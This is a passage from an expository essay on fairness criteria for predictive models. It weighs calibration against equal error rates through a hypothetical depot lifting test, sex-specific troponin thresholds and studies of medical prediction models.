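Predictions for Room B are worse on every measure of error because its coins are harder to predict. This is another example of infra-marginality, but here the base rates are equal. Giving everybody a score of 50% would satisfy all the criteria, but it would mean ignoring the labels.

Hedden argues that even if the organisers attached prizes and penalties to the coin predictions, no one would be treated unfairly because of their room. This answers the possible objection that a prediction about a coin can't be unfair because it has no consequences.

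The argument for calibration is that if the same score meant a different chance of the outcome for each group, people would have to interpret it differently depending on whom it described, which looks like treating people differently because of their group. Hedden claims only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, since a calibrated score could still be unfair in other ways. The other ten criteria can still provide evidence of unfairness, because a large gap in error rates may be a sign something else has gone wrong. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, likewise argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

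Hedden also considers coins without labels. Suppose we know only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30% of the time. A calibrated score then has to use the room. If a rule against using group membership conflicts with calibration, Hedden would be inclined to drop the rule. The depot faced a similar choice, because women needed five more points than men for the same chance of coping and its sex-blind model fitted neither sex.

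### Objections to the coin argument

Few people would dispute the verdict on the coins, but the step from rooms to groups such as men and women is doubtful. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) challenges that step by distinguishing two ways of finding a probability. One can toss a single coin a thousand times, or toss a thousand similar coins once each. A coin's label could come from its own record, but a defendant's risk score comes from what other, similar people did, because no court can release the same person a thousand times.

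Viganò and colleagues think it matters morally whether a prediction about someone uses that person's own data or other people's. A car insurer, for example, could set a driver's premium from the driver's own record or from the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. Many people feel that the second method is at least somewhat wrong because it makes the driver answer for what others did. Several philosophers defend a duty to treat people as individuals, although they allow other considerations to outweigh it, as when a doctor with little time uses group statistics to choose a treatment. Viganò and colleagues argue that if predictions from other people's data always need some justification, part of it could be that the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups. Equal error rates might make it proportionate. The coin case can't rule out this role for equal error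 rates because it uses no one else's data.

Some philosophers reject the distinction. Schauer, for example, holds that all evidence about a person depends on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalising from someone's own past still differs from generalising from other people's.

Their argument allows that fairness may require equal error rates, but gives no reason to believe that it does. Hedden also has a version of the case without coins, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts some real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and people are assigned to rooms at random. The error rates will often differ between the rooms, yet the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. That algorithm could easily have learned from other people's data. A defender of equal error rates therefore has to explain why they matter for men and women but not for random rooms.

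The lifting test is partly a group-based prediction, because it measures the applicant's own lift but uses other workers' records to link lifts to coping with the job. A month's trial on the job would be closer to observing repeatedly how the applicant copes.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that a calibrated score helps people decide what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what they do, and that depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. In one of Hellman's examples, a baby has slept in a room with a bat. The doctor thinks rabies is very unlikely but treats the baby anyway, because the disease is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find against him in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

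Hellman illustrates the gap with an invented disease test for two groups of 100 people. A positive result is right 75% of the time for the Greens and 76% of the time for the Blues, so a doctor has about equally good grounds to believe it in either group. But the test detects 91% of the sick Greens and only 42% of the sick Blues. Hellman proposes comparing the groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the test misses. A high ratio means the test errs towards false alarms for that group. If designers accepted ten missed cases per false alarm for one group and ten false alarms per missed case for the other, they would apply different rules to each.

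Hellman admits that this measure has a weakness, because error rates for a whole group mix people about whom the evidence is strong with people about whom it is weak. The lifting test shows how serious the weakness is. Its ratio is 2.8 for men and 0.36 for women, as if the depot gave men the benefit of the doubt and withheld it from women. For COMPAS, Chouldechova's figures give 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.48 for white defendants. The lifting test has the larger gap, even though it applies one rule to everybody by construction.

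So a gap in error rates gives people reason to investigate, though it doesn't amount to unfairness. Hellman names two things to look for. The records may be biased, as when the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. Or the records may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. If a parole board counts childhood abuse against prisoners because those who were abused reoffend more often, its prediction may be correct, but it adds to the harm the abuse did them.

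Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy, which does narrow the gaps. Suppose the depot found a test twice as precise, so that a person's chance of coping was Φ((x − 55)/5). Sensitivity would rise to 92% for men and 77% for women, and the false positive rates would fall to 23% for men and 8% for women. Both gaps would shrink from 25 points to about 15. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves a related result, which is roughly that a more accurate classifier can depart less from a single threshold on people's true chances.

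### Relaxing the criteria

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem compares average scores and Chouldechova's compares positive predictive values, so neither rules out a calibrated score with equal error rates at one cutoff. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) with working out when such scores exist.

The depot could build a score that is calibrated and has about the same error rates for both sexes. It would sort applicants into an upper and a lower band, with the line at 58.2 for men and 51.8 for women, and score each applicant by the success rate for their sex in that band. Men would score 84% in the upper band and 37% in the lower, and women 63% and 16%. The scores are calibrated because they match the actual success rates. If everyone with a score above 50% passes, about 75% of capable people and 25% of incapable people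 of each sex pass.

The drawback is that a person's score can now be far from their actual chance of coping. A woman who lifts 52 has a 38% chance of coping, but her score is 63% and she passes. A man who lifts 58 has a 62% chance, but his score is 37% and he fails. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a score with only a few broad categories can be calibrated and still conceal different standards for different groups. A depot might have good reasons to use different standards, but it should defend them openly.

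Other proposals weaken a criterion or change the setting. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets. Spanning can coexist with equal error rates even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Hsu and colleagues (2022) look for the best way to approximately satisfy several criteria at once. Jung and colleagues (2020) let people respond to the rule, as would-be offenders might, and find that the rule that deters the most crime also equalises error rates. Their result assumes that the evidence has the same distribution in each group, so it wouldn't carry over to the depot, where capable men lift more than capable women.

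Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, thinks some of the paradoxes come from treating two problems as one: systematic errors in predictions about a group, and unjust decisions about who gets jobs or treatment. On this view, the depot's estimates may be faultless and its hiring could still be unjust. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues against a clean split, holding that predictive models have their own standards of justice, which go beyond accuracy and differ from the standards for the decisions that follow.

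If the right criterion depends on the decision, people can choose one case by case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads against one threshold. For detention, it suggests equal false positive rates, where each false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. The lifting test doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases, because the depot's manager wants to know how likely an applicant is to cope, while a capable applicant wants a fair chance of being hired.

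### When bodies cause the difference

The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the base rates differ, but some of the moral arguments depend heavily on the cause.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's position hardly depends on what caused the gap between groups. They accept that past discrimination helped to produce the racial gap in reoffending and still deny that an accurate estimate is unfair for reflecting it. Hellman's position depends on the cause much more. Most of the strength gap at the depot would come from the effects of testosterone from puberty on, which nobody wronged women by causing. Failing a woman because she lifts 50 does not add to an earlier wrong in the way that marking down an abused prisoner does. The same gap in error rates is therefore weaker evidence of unfairness here than it would be between races. If girls had less chance than boys to train, however, Hellman's objection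 would apply to the part of the gap that this caused.

Biased records are still a danger. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed to higher rates of drunk driving among young men. Justice Brennan doubted the figures, since the police might arrest a reckless young man but see a reckless young woman home. A measurement of grip strength is much harder to distort in this way. But the recorded outcome can be wrong even when the measurement is sound. For example, when doctors miss more heart attacks in women, part of the apparent physiological difference in base rates comes from diagnosis.

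A bodily cause also rules out one remedy. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends ending the conflict between equal pass rates and equal error rates by removing the social causes of the gap in base rates, but no social policy will equalise men's and women's testosterone. The depot can still narrow the gap, because its base rate measures how many people can do a particular job, and the depot designs that job. If it packed lighter crates, so that a lift of 45 rather than 55 gave an even chance of coping, the share of capable women would rise from 36% to 64% and the share of capable men from 64% to 86%, narrowing the gap from 28 points to 22. Hedden makes a similar but more general recommendation that when a fair prediction has bad effects, it may be better to change something other than the prediction.

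The coin argument is somewhat stronger when the gap between groups is physiological. Hedden concedes that real groups differ from the rooms in several ways, including that some have a history of oppression and that group membership can influence the features used in a prediction. The comparison is still imperfect for the lifting test, because sex influences strength. But oppression did not cause most of the strength gap, and the lift measures an ability the job requires.

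In medicine, a physiological gap between the sexes weakens the case for equal pass rates most. If a disease is more common in men for biological reasons, treating equal shares of both sexes means treating healthy women or leaving sick men untreated. Equal error rates hold up better, because they can be defended without appealing to past injustice. A sick woman whom the test misses goes untreated whether biology or prejudice made the disease rarer in women. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) argues that when care is scarce, people with comparable need should have a comparable chance of getting it, and that a model should therefore rank sick people equally well whatever their group. The paper puts this ahead of calibration because the order of the patients decides who gets a place.

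## One pass mark or two

The depot could use the same pass mark for men and women and accept that its error rates will differ between them. Or it could set a separate pass mark for each sex, which would bring some of those rates closer together but have drawbacks.

### The argument for one mark

The case for a single mark rests on three premises:

1. The score is calibrated for both sexes, so the same lift means the same chance of coping with the crates.
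2. Hiring someone who can't cope does the same harm whether that person is a man or a woman, and so does turning away someone who can.
3. Only expected results matter, so the best rule is the one that does the least harm on average.

Let a be the harm of a wrong pass and b the harm of a wrong fail. If an applicant's chance of coping is p, passing them has an expected harm of (1 − p) × a, and failing them has an expected harm of p × b. Passing does less harm when

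p > a/(a + b).

If a and b are the same for both sexes, the required chance is too. Calibration then means that men and women reach that chance at the same lift, which is 55 if the two mistakes do equal harm and 61.7 if a wrong pass does three times as much harm as a wrong fail.

The conclusion also holds if the depot has a fixed number of places. Suppose it set the pass marks at 58 for men and 52 for women. Hiring a man who scored 57 instead of a woman who scored 53 would raise the chance of a capable hire from 42% to 58%. The depot could keep making swaps like this until the two marks were equal.

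### When a premise fails

The score isn't calibrated in the version of the test where women need 5 more points than men for the same chance of coping. To hire everyone with at least an even chance, the depot needs a pass mark of 55 for men and 60 for women. It still requires the same chance of coping from everyone, but that now takes a different pass mark on the lift for each sex.

Even when the score is calibrated, wrong decisions can harm men and women differently. Suppose other employers readily hire men for heavy work but seldom hire women, so a capable woman loses twice as much as a capable man when the depot turns her away. If a wrong pass and a wrong fail are equally harmful for men, their mark stays at 55. For women, the required chance of coping falls to one third and the mark to 50.7. If instead women who couldn't cope suffered injuries twice as bad as men's, the women's mark would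 rise to 59.3. These harms are hard to measure, so an employer could easily choose figures that justify the result it wanted.

The third premise is more a matter of ethics than of fact. Suppose a clinic has 100 doses of a drug for 100 men and 100 women, all of whom will die without it. The drug saves 51% of men and 49% of women, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Giving every dose to men would save 51 people on average, while giving 50 doses to each sex would save 50. Many people would accept one more expected death so that the women had a chance too. They can accept the percentages and value men's and women's lives equally, but still think each patient has a claim to some chance of survival, even if respecting that claim saves fewer people. Someone who applies the same view to hiring might want capable men and capable women to have equal chances of being hired, even if the depot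 ended up with a few more unsuitable workers.

### Four marks for the women

Suppose the depot keeps the men's pass mark at 55 and moves the women's until women match men on one of the measures. The counts below are per 1,000 applicants of each sex.

| What the depot equalises | Mark | Chance at the mark | Pass | Pass, and capable | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
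| Men, for comparison | 55 | 50% | 691 | 549 | 86% | 39% | 79% |
| Women: positive predictive value | 58.5 | 64% | 198 | 157 | 43% | 6% | 79% |
| Women: the mark itself | 55 | 50% | 309 | 220 | 61% | 14% | 71% |
| Women: sensitivity | 48.7 | 26% | 552 | 311 | 86% | 38% | 56% |
| Women: pass rate | 45 | 16% | 691 | 340 | 94% | 55% | 49% |

With a women's mark of 48.7, the depot passes the same share of capable women as of capable men, and the false positive rates nearly match. But a woman with a 26% chance of coping with the job now passes, while a man who lifts 54.7 and has a 49% chance fails. Of the 243 extra women who pass, 91 can do the job and 152 can't, which lowers the women's positive predictive value from 71% to 56%. When base rates differ, an imperfect test can't equalise both error rates and predictive values.

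Equal pass rates would require a pass mark of 45 for women. A woman who scores 45 has a 16% chance of being able to do the job, and just over half of the women who pass would be unable to do it.

An employer who looked only at the people already hired might raise the women's mark instead. At a shared mark of 55, the women who pass do slightly worse on the job than the men who pass, and raising the women's mark to 58.5 would close that gap. The depot would then turn away women with a 60% chance of coping while hiring men with a 50% chance.

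We can use the formula for the required chance in reverse to work out what each pass mark implies about the relative harm of a wrong pass and a wrong fail. If the two are equally harmful for men, a women's mark of 48.7 minimises harm only if turning away a capable woman does 2.8 times as much harm as hiring one who can't cope. For a mark of 45, it must do 5.3 times as much harm. Anyone who recommends either mark has to defend a ratio like that or reject the premise that only expected results matter.

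### Shared thresholds in medical models

Like the lifting test, medical models often rank people about equally well within each sex but make different errors for men and women at a shared threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 133 models on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. They built the models from 13 public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each condition. They gave each model one threshold, chosen to catch 80% of the cases in a validation set.

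The researchers compared men and women within each of five collections of chest X-rays. In four collections, the false positive rate differed significantly between the sexes in many models, from 36 of 90 in one collection to 46 of 54 in another. The AUROC differed significantly in only one collection, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart, and they ranked women's images better than men's. The researchers may have missed smaller differences, since a sex gap in AUROC below about 0.035, averaged over hospitals, would usually not have been significant.

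In the largest collection, the sex with the lower false positive rate also had the lower sensitivity in 102 of 117 models. If the two rates were unrelated, that would have happened in about 59. One sex therefore tended to get higher scores, as men do on the lift, rather than simply less accurate ones.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold before retraining a model, although they didn't test separate thresholds. Whether two thresholds would be better depends on whether the models are calibrated within each sex, as the lifting test is. The comparison covered rankings and error rates, which can't show whether they are.

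Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tried separate thresholds for men and women in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a 2022 American health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack, about 25,000 of 442,067 respondents. With a single threshold set to catch at least 85% of these cases, their main model caught 89.0% of the men's and 75.4% of the women's. Over five runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points.

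Using a separate threshold for each sex shrank the sensitivity gap to 1.3 points and the gap in false positive rates from 14.1 points to 0.7. Across both sexes, the model correctly cleared 66.3% of people without a past heart attack, down only slightly from 67.9%. But the gap in positive predictive value grew from 3.8 points to 7.0, which is large for this model because the overall figures imply that only about one in seven of the people it flagged had had a heart attack. Deleting the model's sex terms worked less well, leaving a sensitivity gap of 4.3 points.

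These results depend on respondents' own reports of a diagnosis, so the cases exclude anyone who had died of a heart attack or never received a diagnosis. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women, some of the women counted as false alarms had actually had a heart attack, and the positive predictive value for women was higher than it appeared.

Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, followed 96 physically active people with unstable ankles for two years. Of these, 28 of the 49 men and 13 of the 47 women sprained the same ankle again. The main model ranked people about equally well in both sexes (AUROC 0.77 for men, 0.78 for women). With one threshold for both sexes, it identified 26 of the 28 reinjured men but only 8 of the 13 reinjured women. The gap in false positive rates was even wider, at 38 percentage points.

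Separate thresholds cut the larger of the two gaps to 16 points. But there were so few reinjured women that a single case changes their sensitivity by almost 8 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap ran from 4 to 43 points. In another of the three models Hwang and colleagues audited, separate thresholds cut the larger gap only from 23 points to 20.

What happens to the people a model flags also matters. If the flag led to some extra balance training, false alarms would do little harm, and that would be as good a reason to lower the men's threshold as the women's.

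### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

The depot could also equalise sensitivity by raising the men's mark to about 61.6. Only 61% of capable men would then pass, the same share as among capable women. Per 1,000 male applicants, the depot would turn away an additional 161 capable men and avoid hiring 95 men who couldn't cope. No woman's result would change. Philosophers call this levelling down, and object that it can make one group worse off without making anyone in the other group better off.

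A pneumonia study shows that a smaller gap between the sexes can hide such a change. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained a neural network to detect the disease on X-rays and tested it on 500 men and 500 women, half of whom had pneumonia. The network used one threshold for both sexes and wrongly flagged 73 of the 250 healthy women and 55 of the 250 healthy men. They then retrained it with balanced batches of men and women and a penalty for using features that revealed a patient's sex. The retrained network wrongly flagged 69 women and 63 men.

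The gap in false alarms had shrunk by twelve people, from 18 to 6, but eight of the twelve came from extra false alarms among men and only four from fewer false alarms among women. Correctly detected cases rose from 205 to 215 in men and from 200 to 201 in women, so the sensitivity gap widened from 2.0 points to 5.6. Men got more false alarms but also more correct diagnoses, partly because the retrained network had a lower threshold. The changes are also small enough to be partly chance. Haupt and colleagues conclude that nobody should call the retrained network fairer for every purpose. A hospital that screens for pneumonia might care most about missed cases, whereas one that wants to avoid needless antibiotics might care more about false alarms.

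The levelling-down objection is strong against anyone who thinks only equality matters, but few people think that. Someone who wants equal sensitivity can also want it to be high, and can rule out any change that helps no one. One way is to set a minimum sensitivity for each group. In the heart-attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues set each sex's threshold to reach the overall sensitivity of about 85%, which lowered men's sensitivity from 89%. With a minimum of 85% instead, they could have left the men's threshold alone and lowered only the women's. Compared with equal sensitivity, this would have missed fewer men with a past heart attack but flagged more healthy men.

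The objection has less force when places are limited, because a place that one applicant loses goes to another. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the depot for 1,000 jobs. A shared mark of 55 would fill the jobs exactly, and 769 of the people hired would be capable. To fill the jobs with equal sensitivity for both sexes, the depot would need marks of 58.2 for men and 51.8 for women. It would then hire 52 more capable women and 69 fewer capable men, a net loss of 17 capable workers. If it gave each sex 500 jobs, it would hire 38 fewer capable workers than with the shared mark. These losses are modest, and someone who values equal chances could reasonably accept them.

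### Two limits for troponin

Doctors already use separate thresholds for men and women in the troponin test for heart attacks. By convention, the threshold is the 99th percentile among healthy people, the level that only one in a hundred exceeds. Healthy men have more troponin in their blood than healthy women, probably in part because their hearts have more muscle. *Adoption of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin for risk stratification* reports thresholds of 34 nanograms per litre for men and 16 for women on Abbott's troponin I test. On Roche's troponin T test, they are 16 for men and 9 for women.

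Separate limits of this kind give healthy men and healthy women the same false positive rate, 1%. They don't guarantee equal sensitivity, or that a woman at her limit is as likely to be having a heart attack as a man at his. The single-mark argument supports separate limits only if those two chances are equal, because the limits then apply the same standard of risk to everyone.

Some evidence suggests that a given troponin level is more worrying in a woman than in a man. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* cites a study of 19,501 people in which a troponin T level of 10 nanograms per litre multiplied the risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by 9.7 in women and 5.6 in men, compared with people who had almost no measurable troponin. But a doctor deciding whom to treat needs the absolute risk. If women with almost no troponin had about 58% of the risk of similar men,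 men and women with a level of 10 would have the same risk.

High-STEACS, a Scottish trial of 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack or a related condition, tested separate limits for men and women. Ten hospitals switched in a random order to a more sensitive troponin I test with limits of 34 for men and 16 for women. The main outcome was another heart attack or a cardiovascular death within a year. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that the separate limits identified five times more additional women than men with heart-muscle injury. Yet women received about half as many treatments for coronary artery disease as men, and outcomes did not improve.

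The extra diagnoses alone can't show that the new limits are better, because a lower limit for women will always classify more women as injured. The lack of improvement may mean that the extra women had little to gain from treatment, or that they would have benefited but doctors did not treat them. In TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, a cardiologist named Hayes argued that better tests need a plan for acting on the results. The hospitals also changed the test and the limits at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

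*Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* cites a Swedish study of 12,489 patients in which separate troponin limits for men and women had no major effect on cardiovascular outcomes. The hazard ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

Separate limits may matter less for diagnosing heart attacks than for detecting heart-muscle injury more broadly. In *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, Rubini Giménez, Koechlin and colleagues compared one limit with two in patients with a suspected heart attack. Separate limits changed the diagnosis for only 27 patients (0.4%). Twelve women gained a diagnosis of heart attack and 15 men lost one. A single limit had similar sensitivity and specificity in both sexes, while separate limits created differences, and the researchers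 favoured a single limit. These results may differ from those of High-STEACS because many people having a heart attack have troponin levels well above either limit, so the choice mostly affects people with milder injury.

Doctors also use a much lower threshold to rule out a heart attack, and separate thresholds for men and women seem less useful for that purpose. A study reported by MIMS found that a shared threshold of 5 nanograms per litre was safe and effective for both sexes (*Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients*, 2024). In an American cohort, Montgomery, Ashburn and Snavely found no safety advantage in separate thresholds (*Sex‐specific high‐sensitivity troponin T cut‐points have similar safety but lower efficacy*, 2025).

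Countries have followed different conventions. In the patients studied in *Application of the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction in Clinical Practice*, Scottish hospitals used separate limits for men and women for troponin I, while Swedish hospitals used a single limit of 14 for troponin T. In August 2026, four heart organisations published the Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, which defines heart-muscle injury by sex-specific limits (Nedungadi, *Top Things to Know*, 2026). The reason given, HCPLive (2026) reported, is that a uniform limit systematically misses injury in women. The World Heart Federation likewise argues in *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis* (2026) that separate limits can help doctors recognise more heart attacks in women. This is a reasonable case for using separate limits to find injuries, but trials so far have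 not shown that women live longer or have fewer heart attacks as a result.

CODE-MI, a Canadian-led trial, is a more direct test because it introduces a lower limit for women in hospitals that already use a high-sensitivity troponin test. Its Syfrah listing gives a start date of February 2020, a target of 24,000 participants and an expected completion date that has now passed. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* lists it as active but no longer recruiting. The investigators expect the lower limit to improve women's assessment, treatment and outcomes. If doctors treat the additional women it identifies and their outcomes still don't improve, the case for a separate limit will be much weaker.

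## Leaving sex out, putting it in, or fitting two models

Separate pass marks leave everyone's score unchanged. The depot could instead change the model that produces the score, either by adding each applicant's sex as an input or by fitting one model to men and another to women.

### Four model forms

Take the version of the lifting test in which women need 5 more points than men for the same chance of coping. X is the lifting score, and G is 1 for women and 0 for men. The depot can model the chance of coping in four ways:

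- sex-blind: Φ(a + bX)
- sex-aware, with a sex term: Φ(a + bX + cG)
- sex-aware, with an interaction: Φ(a + bX + cG + dXG)
- separate models: Φ(a₁ + b₁X) for men and Φ(a₂ + b₂X) for women

The first three resemble the lines in Cleary's test, but the depot has to choose one to use, not just find out whether the sexes differ.

The sex-blind form is enough when men and women with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, even if their average scores are far apart. Adding the sex term shifts the women's whole curve sideways by a fixed number of points. With a = −5.5, b = 0.1 and c = −0.5, the shift is exactly the five-point difference.

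A sex term isn't enough when each extra point on the lift adds a full point to a man's grade but only half a point to a woman's. Suppose the average man lifts 60 and gets a grade of 60, and the average woman lifts 50 and gets 50. With equal numbers of men and women, a model with only a sex term would use a slope of 0.75 for everyone. It would predict both averages correctly, but it would predict 65 for a woman who lifts 70, whose expected grade is 60, and 75 for a man who lifts 80, whose expected grade is 80. An interaction between sex and lift gives each sex its own slope and fixes both errors.

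With a single input, the interaction form and the separate models make the same predictions. With many inputs, their predictions can differ, because an analyst might let sex change the weight on the lifting score but not on age, whereas separate models let every weight differ. None of the four forms corrects for a foreman's careless records or a missing measurement of grip.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) show in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* that adding a sex term to a single model can fail badly. In their extreme example, an input raises the chance of the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. A single linear model has to give that input one weight, so it can't beat guessing in both groups at once, even if group membership is also an input. They prove that, for linear models and for decision trees of limited size, some datasets allow separate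 models to make no errors while the best shared model gets at least a quarter of cases wrong.

*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) measures the benefit of splitting, or fitting a separate model for each group, as the worse-served group's error under the best sex-blind model minus the worse-served group's error under the best separate models. With unlimited data this benefit is never negative. It is largest when the relation between inputs and outcome differs between the groups but the inputs themselves overlap. If hardly any man and woman had the same lifting score, a flexible sex-blind model could serve both sexes well by fitting one curve to the low scores and another to the high ones. But at the depot many men and women score between 50 and 60, so no sex-blind model can be accurate for both.

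### The cost of extra freedom

Real depots have limited data, and their records may include few women. Suppose a depot has records of thousands of men and only n women, and that workers' grades scatter around the expected grade with a standard deviation of 10. A sex-blind line would follow the men and be about 5 points too high for women, a squared error of 25. A sex term removes that error, but the depot has to estimate it from n women, and the imprecision adds an average squared error of about 100/n. If the depot estimates k numbers from the women's records alone, the added error is about 100k/n.

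Setting the cost equal to the error it removes gives the number of women at which each form starts to pay off:

| What the depot estimates from women's records | k | Women needed if the true gap is 5 points | If it is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sex term | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| An intercept and a slope | 2 | 8 | 200 |
| A separate model with 40 inputs | 41 | 164 | 4,100 |

The numbers for new applicants would be somewhat higher, because the formula describes the women already in the records. Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias comes from a model too rigid to fit the true pattern, and more data doesn't remove it. Variance comes from estimating too many quantities from too few people.

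Zhang, Ye and Zhao (2022), in *Comparison of Methods Utilizing Sex-Specific PRSs Derived From GWAS Summary Statistics*, found the same pattern in polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. They simulated traits and varied the genetic correlation between the sexes, which is 1 when the effects in women and men match perfectly. With 5,000 people of each sex, scores built from pooled data predicted best even at a correlation of 0.5. With 25,000 of each, sex-specific scores predicted better at 0.5 but not at 0.8. With 100,000 of each, they also predicted better at 0.8. The best sex-specific scores were weighted combinations of a women's score and a men's score, so predictions for each sex still used data from the other.

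Dwork and colleagues work out when a group should stop borrowing. Let Δ be a limit on how much the sexes can disagree about the candidate models: if one model's error rate is 3 points lower than another's for men, the difference for women is within Δ of that. If the depot has at least

(2/Δ²) × ln(2C/δ)

women, where C is the number of candidate models and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, it does best by their error bound to ignore the men's records when fitting the women's model. With fewer women, it should use the men's records at a reduced weight. For 1,000 candidate models, a Δ of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the line falls at about 2,100 women. This is a worst-case calculation, and in their experiments on several dozen data sets Dwork and colleagues picked the weight by trial on held-back data instead. When they didn't borrow at all, separate models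 did significantly worse than a shared one on a number of the data sets.

Even large medical databases can have too few cases for separate models. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus used Dutch primary-care records to predict hospital readmission in 44,938 patients and dementia within five years in 30,985. The shared models could use sex as an input. Separate models for men and women didn't rank patients better overall or give more accurate probabilities. For dementia, one method's AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.814 for men and from 0.833 to 0.828 for women, and the gaps in error rates between the sexes grew. Only about 360 of the men developed dementia, so the separate model for men had few cases to learn from.

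### Deleting sex

If an organisation removes sex from the data to avoid discrimination, the model can still partly infer it from other inputs.

Suppose the depot drops sex but records height, and that men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, each with a standard deviation of 7 cm. Height alone would then identify a person's sex correctly about 82% of the time. In the five-point version of the test, shorter people do worse than their lifting scores suggest, so a flexible model would lower their predicted chances. For people who lift 55, it would predict a 34% chance at 165 cm and a 47% chance at 178 cm. These predictions would be nearly right for women and men of average height, whose actual chances are 31% and 50%, but the model would badly underrate short men and overrate tall women.

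If the crates really are awkward for small people, however, height isn't a proxy for sex. A short man would struggle as much as a short woman, and the model that includes height would correctly give him a lower score. The depot can check this by comparing how well men and women of the same height and lifting score handle the crates.

When a model leaves out sex and its other inputs reveal little about it, the model stays wrong for one sex or both. Recidivism scores are the standard example. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score based on the record alone overstates their risk. A judge who detained everyone with a COMPAS score of 7 or more would lock up women who, on the Broward County figures, were no more dangerous than men who scored 5 and went free. Including sex in the model would help women here. The example depends only on a difference between the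 sexes that the other inputs don't capture, not on physiology.

### Letting each group choose

If the depot does use sex, it can ask whether men and women would each want it to. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, turn this into two conditions. If R is a model's error rate among new people of one sex, the conditions for women are:

- R(women's model) ≤ R(sex-blind model)
- R(women's model) ≤ R(men's model)

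The same must hold for men, with the roles reversed. The first condition is called rationality and the second envy-freeness. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) explains that under these conditions, most people in each group would keep the model they had if they could pick any of them. Some women might still get a worse prediction from the women's model, since the conditions concern the group's average error.

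Neither condition requires equal accuracy for men and women. Ustun and colleagues argue that this suits medicine, where the aim is to do the best for each patient and harm no one. In their example of two groups with opposite patterns, separate models are wrong 33% of the time in each group, while a single model that had to be equally accurate for both would be wrong 50% of the time in each.

Separate models always meet both conditions when data is unlimited, but with limited data Ustun and colleagues can guarantee this only for large groups. For two groups, 1,000 candidate models and a 10-point advantage for each group's own model in the training data, their formula requires about 46,000 people of each sex. In practice, they split the data by one attribute at a time and drop a set of models if a test on held-back data finds a group that would do better with another model. On a sleep-apnoea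 data set with six groups, the procedure produced just two models, and one group's accuracy rose by 31 percentage points. On arrest records from the COMPAS data, separate logistic regressions for all six groups violated the conditions three times, while the procedure's two models never did.

Adding sex to a single model can also make it less accurate for some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, fitted a logistic regression to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, then fitted it again with terms for sex and age group. The overall error on these people fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, and for women under 30 it fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

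These harms can occur because the model adds up fixed effects of sex and age. If being young and being female each usually raise the risk, the model gives young women the highest predicted risk, even if their actual risk is low. A term for each combination of age and sex would fix this, but the smallest groups here had fewer than 50 people each.

In four of six clinical data sets, the usual approach of adding simple group terms to a logistic regression significantly raised the error rate for at least one group, or gave a group worse predictions than it would have got by claiming to be another group. None of the other ways of including the groups avoided this problem in all six. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend checking each group and using the model without group terms for any group that is harmed. A depot that found its sex-aware model worse for women could keep it for men and use the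 sex-blind one for women.

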